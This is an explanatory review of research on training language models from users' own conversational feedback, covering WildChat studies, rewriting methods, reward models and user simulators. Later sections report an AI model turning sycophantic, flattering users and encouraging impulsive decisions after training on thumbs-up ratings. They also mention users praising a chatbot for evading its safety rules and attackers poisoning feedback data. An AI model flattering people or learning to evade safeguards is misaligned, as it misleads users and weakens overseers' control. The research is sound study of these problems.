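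Criteria that doctors write for specific conversations apply only to those conversations, whereas a constitution covers requests that nobody has anticipated. However, a judge using a constitution has more to work out. A doctor can write that the answer must tell this user to call an ambulance, but a judge asked "Is the answer truthful?" has to find out what is true.

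## Learning from users' own conversations

When a model scores answers against a constitution or a doctor's rubric, someone other than the user has decided what a good answer is. But the user knows what they wanted. For example, a user who asked for career ideas might reply that most of them assume they can afford to quit their job. In that reply, the user judges the answer, gives the reason and adds a fact that was missing from the prompt.

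The strongest argument for training on users' own conversations is that users know what they wanted. A labeler ranking the same responses has to guess, and a model playing the user can only make up objections that a typical user might have. Real users also react to answers they actually received, so their feedback keeps up with the model as it changes. A company with millions of users gets this feedback without paying anyone to write it.

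### What people type after an answer

Most public research on learning from users' conversations uses WildChat, a dataset whose creators gave people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their conversation logs. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) consider WildChat closer to everyday use than LMSYS-Chat-1M, which was collected from a website where many visitors were testing the chatbots.

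Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o sort WildChat's user messages into five types:

| Type of message | Share of user messages |
|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
| Another try at the same request, with feedback | 26.51% |
| Another try, without feedback | 4.77% |
| Positive feedback | 1.25% |

After the fifth turn, 83 percent of user messages were attempts that included feedback. These messages averaged 272 characters, compared with 725 for first requests.

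The 26.51 percent figure depends heavily on what counts as feedback. In one published example, a user asks about the cultural meaning of wearing a hood in a fictional world, then asks how the world's social classes see it. Jin and colleagues count the second message as feedback on an unsatisfactory answer, but it could easily be a satisfied user's next question.

Their figures imply that about 36 percent of follow-up messages contain feedback. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 follow-ups and found that 17 percent were negative and 1 percent positive. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used stricter criteria and found dissatisfaction in 9 percent of the conversations that went beyond one exchange, and satisfaction in under 4 percent. Praise was rare in all three studies. Satisfied people usually leave without comment, but so do people who have given up,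 and their logs look the same.

Jin and colleagues also argue that WildChat is more diverse than existing preference data. Across 500 examples from each dataset, the average distance between pairs was 0.865 for WildChat, 0.751 for Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 0.848 for NVIDIA's HelpSteer2. The 0.017 lead over HelpSteer2 is too small to support much of an argument. The two datasets also have similar origins, since NVIDIA took most of HelpSteer2's prompts from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared.

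### Two ways to train on the replies

Jin and colleagues developed two methods and tested them on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both use a profile of each user, which a model writes from the user's past messages. The profile lists up to five points about how the user likes to be answered, such as with statistics or in plain language.

The first method, user-guided rewriting, starts from messages that contain feedback. The model revises its earlier answer to address the complaint. For example, it might remove the ideas that require quitting from the career list. The model then trains on the two answers with DPO, with the revised answer as the preferred one and the original as the rejected one. The prompt includes the profile, so the model can learn which kinds of answers different kinds of users prefer.

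The other method, user-based rewards, also works for requests that users didn't follow up on. The model writes 64 answers to a request, and an existing reward model scores them based on the user's profile. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form a pair for training with an online version of DPO.

In both methods, a model wrote both answers in every pair. The users supplied the requests, the complaints and the history behind the profiles.

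The researchers also replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from Llama, because they didn't want to train on GPT outputs. The users were complaining about ChatGPT's replies, so some of their complaints may not fit Llama's. One user who had asked for a 2,000-word essay wrote "i said 2000 + word", which makes no sense as feedback if Llama's essay was long enough. Replacing the replies loses one of the main advantages of user feedback, which is that it responds to the model's actual answer. A company training on its own logs wouldn't have this problem.

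### How much the feedback added

To test the methods, Jin and colleagues held back the last five conversations of 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones and judged which the user would prefer, given their profile. The table also shows two standard tests, with AlpacaEval 2.0 corrected for length:

| Training | Win rate on users' conversations | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
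|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3 |
| Answers rewritten without the feedback | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0 |
| Answers rewritten with the feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2 |
| Rewards without user profiles | 47.9% | 77.0% | 64.4 |
| Rewards with user profiles | 51.3% | 77.9% | 64.3 |

On users' conversations, the full method gained 19.5 points. Having the model answer again from scratch, without seeing the user's feedback, gained 13.8, so the feedback itself added 5.7. On AlpacaEval, the feedback added only half a point.

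The win rate of 77.9 percent on AlpacaEval is high for a model of this size, but the same training without profiles reached 77.0, so nearly all of the gain came from the reward model and online training. AlpacaEval's prompts have no user history, so profiles were unlikely to help much. They helped more with personalisation, raising the win rate from 52.7 to 61.0 percent.

Ten people also judged 50 exchanges each. They preferred the model trained on guided rewrites to the original Llama 72.6 percent of the time, and the one trained on user-based rewards 74.0 percent of the time. This confirms that the training worked, but nobody compared models trained with feedback to models trained without it. The participants were judging answers to other people's requests, as labelers do.

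Filtering mattered most. Guided rewriting gained 23.4 points on users' conversations with filtering and only 2.5 without it. One of the filters discards a rewrite if the reward model scores it below the original, so a user's complaint doesn't affect training if acting on it lowers the answer's score.

Variety among users helped too. Data from 1,268 people worked better than the same amount from ten.

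Jin and colleagues also report that guided rewriting raised the average score on four reasoning tests from 26.5 to 31.8. The user feedback in that experiment was simulated. The researchers took 10,000 incorrect solutions to mathematics problems from a dataset in which people had marked each step as right or wrong, and added a comment pointing to the first bad step, such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error." The result shows that a model can learn from being told where it went wrong, but annotators rather than real users found the errors.

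*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a newer method that needs no rewriting. The model recomputes the probability of each token in its earlier answer with the user's follow-up in its context. If the user replies that they can't afford to quit, for example, the probability of "Quit" as the start of an idea might fall. Training then moves the model towards these revised probabilities. This is a form of distillation in which the teacher is the same model with the follow-up in its context. Training on WildChat this way improved results on standard tests of alignment and instruction following without harming other abilities.

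### Turning complaints into pairs or ratings

Shi and colleagues had built comparisons from WildChat a year earlier. They used GPT-4 to look for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for a revision. GPT-4 then summarised what the user seemed to want, for example concise and direct answers, and wrote a new answer with that summary as an instruction. The new answer became the preferred one, and the answer the user had complained about became the rejected one. In another version, the model being trained wrote both answers. The dataset has 20,281 examples.

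Shi and colleagues compared user feedback with UltraFeedback, a dataset of model-judged comparisons. They had GPT-4 write new answers for both datasets, then trained three small models on each. On length-corrected AlpacaEval, user feedback scored higher than UltraFeedback for Phi 3 (34.9 vs. 32.5) and Llama 3 (34.2 vs. 32.2) but lower for Qwen 2 (39.4 vs. 40.6). When the models wrote their own training answers, user feedback scored higher for all three, by 1.3 to 4.3 points.

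These gains are modest and may not come from the feedback. The two datasets also have different prompts, and WildChat's are much longer and often include several turns. The study has no control comparable to rewriting the answers without the feedback, which accounted for much of the improvement in the later experiment.

Peng and colleagues used the replies to train a reward model, without making any pairs. A model sorted users' reactions into five levels, from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction. The researchers dropped the unclear middle level, which left 186,000 answers with ratings from 1 to 4. For each answer, the reward model predicts the probability that the rating *y* is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and its score is

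$$R = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3)$$

If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, the score is 2.7.

This reward model's scores are meant to be comparable between prompts, unlike those of a Bradley–Terry reward model. As a result, it may partly learn which requests are hard, because people who ask for something difficult are more likely to complain about any answer. Comparing two answers to the same prompt avoids this problem.

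The researchers treat a relevant follow-up question as a sign of satisfaction. By that standard, the question about hoods and social classes would probably count as approval, but Jin and colleagues used it as a reason to reject the answer. Researchers still have to decide what users meant by the messages in the logs.

The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model did best on questions where the wrong answer looks polished. On the hard part of RM-Bench it scored 69.7 percent, compared with 62.8 for the best of eight older reward models. It was worse at predicting which answers people prefer, scoring 62.5 percent when the best score was 64.6. On JudgeBench it scored 66.0, well below the 73.7 of NVIDIA's much larger reward model, which was trained on specialists' comparisons. Its strength on correctness may also come partly from Qwen3, the model it started from, which is newer than the models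 the other reward models started from.

Online DPO with this reward model raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average on six tests from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 for a conventional reward model. As in the earlier study, the same amount of data worked better when it came from more people.

A small number of bad labels made a reward model much worse at judging refusals. Users often complain when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request, which can cause a good refusal to be labeled as bad. The researchers found and corrected 572 such cases. In tests, a smaller version of the reward model scored the proper refusal higher 90.4 percent of the time with the correction, but only 28.5 percent without it. The correction also made the reward model favor refusals too much. On harmless requests, it scored the helpful answer higher 72 percent of the time with the correction and 97 percent without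 it.

### A correction may help only one person

Liu and colleagues had reached a less encouraging conclusion about training on feedback. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers for 20,000 WildChat conversations in several ways, and fine-tuned two models with 7 billion parameters on each set. MT-Bench has short questions, while WildBench has longer and harder requests from real users:

| Training answers | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
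|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers revised to address the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint gave the best scores on MT-Bench but much worse ones on WildBench. One explanation the researchers offer is that WildBench requests are already explicit, and a model that has learned to anticipate unstated wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely.

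The career prompt shows how this could happen. In training, the model sees the original request and a list revised for someone who can't afford to quit. The revised list is better for that person, but nothing in the prompt explains why, so the model could learn to give a similar list to someone with plenty of savings.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) try to separate these cases in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan, that feedback helps with personalisation but shouldn't change the recipe everyone else gets. They had a model keep only feedback that would apply to anyone asking the same question, and it kept 47.9 percent. The model would probably discard the reply about not being able to quit.

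They also dispute the conclusion that feedback is a poor training signal, which they attribute to the way researchers have tested it. In 1,000 real conversations, a large model revising its answer addressed the user's complaint 89 percent of the time when it saw the feedback and 70 percent when it didn't. For a small model, the figures were 53 and 26 percent. A separate judge, which didn't see the complaint, then compared the two revisions. When only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred it just 34 percent of the time for the large model and 54 percent for the small one.

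The judge's failure matters more than the unsurprising finding that a model deals with more complaints when it can read them. But the evidence for that failure from real conversations is shaky, because people agreed only weakly with the automatic decisions about whether a revision had fixed the problem. In a cleaner test, the researchers deliberately put an error into each answer, and the judge preferred the corrected answer 54.6 percent of the time for the large model and 80.9 percent for the small one. Judges also did worse on errors they couldn't have fixed without help, which suggests that users notice some of what model judges miss.

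If so, the GPT-4 scores in the table may understate the feedback's value. But if GPT-4 overlooked improvements, that would explain a missing gain more easily than a fall from 51.7 to 31.8. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also only had models revise answers and didn't train any. Feedback is clearly informative about the conversation it came from, but the evidence that it improves answers to other people is much weaker. A better test would train models with and without the feedback and have people use both kinds for their own tasks.

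### Using a model as the user

A developer who can't easily get real users' reactions might generate them instead, usually by telling a chat model to play a user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 real people. The simulators made tasks too easy and gave uniformly positive feedback, while people expressed dissatisfaction when it was warranted. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also reports a large gap between real users and the 24 simulators it tested on coding and writing tasks.

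Training a model to be a good assistant seems to make it worse at playing a user. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) had models playing the user ask a multiple-choice question, after which the assistant said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o stayed in the user role only 39 percent of the time and otherwise tried to answer its own question. The smaller GPT-4o-mini stayed in the role 80 percent of the time.

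The researchers then built UserLM by training a pretrained model to predict the user's side of 343,951 WildChat conversations. It stayed in the user's role 94 percent of the time and was far better at ending conversations at the right time. When GPT-4o helped a simulated user with mathematics and coding tasks, it succeeded 74.6 percent of the time with another copy of GPT-4o as the user and 57.4 percent of the time with UserLM.

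That drop doesn't prove that UserLM is realistic, because UserLM often made the tasks harder by adding its own requirements, such as forbidding a built-in function. The researchers didn't have people attempt the same tasks, so it isn't clear which score is closer to real use.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, ran a more direct test. They trained copies of a small assistant by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. Model judges, which could see what the user was trying to achieve, scored the conversations. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the original:

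| Simulated user in training | WildBench | Real participants |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model told to play a user | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Chat model with a real opening message | 59.9% | |
| Chat model told to adopt a personality | 61.3% | |
| Model fine-tuned on WildChat users | 68.4% | 58.1% |
| Larger fine-tuned model | 75.0% | |

The last column comes from a study in which 283 people each worked on a piece of writing with two of the assistants for at least five turns. Training an assistant against a chat model playing a user made no detectable difference for these people. Training against the simulator that had learned from real users helped, and people preferred that assistant to the other trained one 57.3 percent of the time. Larger fine-tuned models made better simulated users, but larger chat models did not.

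Simulated users can therefore partly replace real ones, provided that they are built from real users' conversations. The assistant trained this way also did best with a second simulator, built from later conversations with different chatbots, so the data did not go out of date immediately. The experiment used a small assistant, and the participants did only writing tasks. A simulator also can't reproduce complaints that no one has made yet, such as irritation with a habit that first appears in the newest model.

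### What people prefer and what people say

In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that a model trained on human preferences can be bad at imitating people because the answers people prefer differ from the answers they give. Someone may want a patient, thorough reply from an assistant but write a short and careless one themselves. The researchers call this difference the Turing-test gap.

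Suppose a model already matches human behaviour, so that it gives each answer *y* the probability *p*(*y*) that a person would. The equation behind DPO then gives the best possible result of training on a reward *r* with penalty weight β:

$$p_{\text{new}}(y)\propto p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose 70 percent of people would answer a question briefly and 30 percent thoroughly, the thorough answer earns a reward 1 higher, and β is 1. The new probability of a thorough answer is 0.3 × 2.72 divided by (0.7 + 0.3 × 2.72), or about 54 percent. The model now gives the preferred answer more often, but its mix of answers is less like people's. Any reward that favours some answers over others has this effect, even if people wrote every answer and made every judgment.

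The researchers tested this with answers and votes from Reddit and Stack Exchange. They trained models on the same human-written answers, either weighting them equally or giving popular ones more weight. Favoring popular answers made the models better at matching people's preferences and worse at predicting new human answers. In 40 runs that assigned the same unequal weights at random, the models got worse at predicting human answers every time, without getting better at matching preferences. DPO had a similar effect on models that had first learned to imitate the human answers.

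If the starting model is unlike people, preference training can sometimes bring it closer, as it did in three of four tests of generated answers. But fine-tuning directly on human answers was the most reliable way to make a model's answers resemble them.

These were forum answers rather than messages to a chatbot, but the same reasoning fits the results on simulated users. To improve an assistant, a developer can use people's replies as evidence of what they prefer. To improve a simulated user, the developer should train a model to reproduce those replies, including the vague and impatient ones.

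### When approval becomes the target

Users know what they wanted, but not always whether an answer was good for them. The clearest warning is OpenAI's April 25, 2025 update to GPT-4o, which flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own. One was an extra reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said user feedback had probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also thought ChatGPT's memory of past conversations might have contributed in some cases.

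Adding a small reward based on users' thumbs ratings can change which answer training favors. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while the thumbs-based reward gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If the thumbs-based reward counts for 20 percent of the total, the candid answer scores higher, 0.86 to 0.82. At 30 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.83 to 0.79. OpenAI hasn't published the weights it uses.

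Before the update's release, automatic evaluations looked good and users in a limited trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific release test for sycophancy and went ahead. The trial had much the same weakness as the thumbs-up data, since both measured whether people liked the model at the time. A user might give a thumbs-up to advice to quit their job, for example, long before finding out how it turns out.

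OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when metrics looked good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions and to let some users try new versions early and comment on them. It continued to use user feedback. Written corrections may be safer than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because users can explain what was wrong, but users can also ask for agreement. If a user tells the model to stop criticising their plan, the feedback is clear, but a rewrite that follows it will be more sycophantic.

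### Privacy and manipulation

Consent to share a conversation doesn't necessarily cover everything a developer might do with it. Jin and colleagues' methods combine messages into profiles, though a person may have written those messages months apart and for different purposes. Someone who agreed to help improve a chatbot may not expect their messages to be used to describe them. Liu and colleagues warn that training on dialogues can leak private information, and they ask others to use their method only for research.

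Keeping only the feedback that applies to everyone would reduce the privacy problem, because it would remove many personal facts, such as a user's diet or lack of savings. But it would also remove much of what makes a user's reply more informative than a labeler's guess. Developers who want personalised answers will need to keep some of those facts, and Jin and colleagues leave ways of doing this privately to future work.

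Some users also try to change a model for the worse. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who says they prefer unfiltered answers. Liu and colleagues found that prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users were praising a chatbot for getting around its own safety rules, so a developer that rewards whatever users praise would train the model to do it again.

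The usual defence is to limit what the feedback can do. Shi and colleagues told the rewriting model that its answer should be safe and passed some conversations through a moderation filter, though they admit this isn't foolproof. Jin and colleagues gave a similar instruction and excluded users with more than 100 conversations, because programs had often generated those conversations. Capping each person's share of the data should also limit any one user's influence, and it may do little harm to the results, since data from more varied users worked better.

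These filters deal mainly with noise and careless or abusive users. A determined attacker could open many accounts and have a model write plausible complaints from each, and realistic user simulators would make that easier. On average, a detector of machine-written text gave real users' messages a 90 percent chance of being human-written and gave messages from the simulator UserLM an 80 percent chance.
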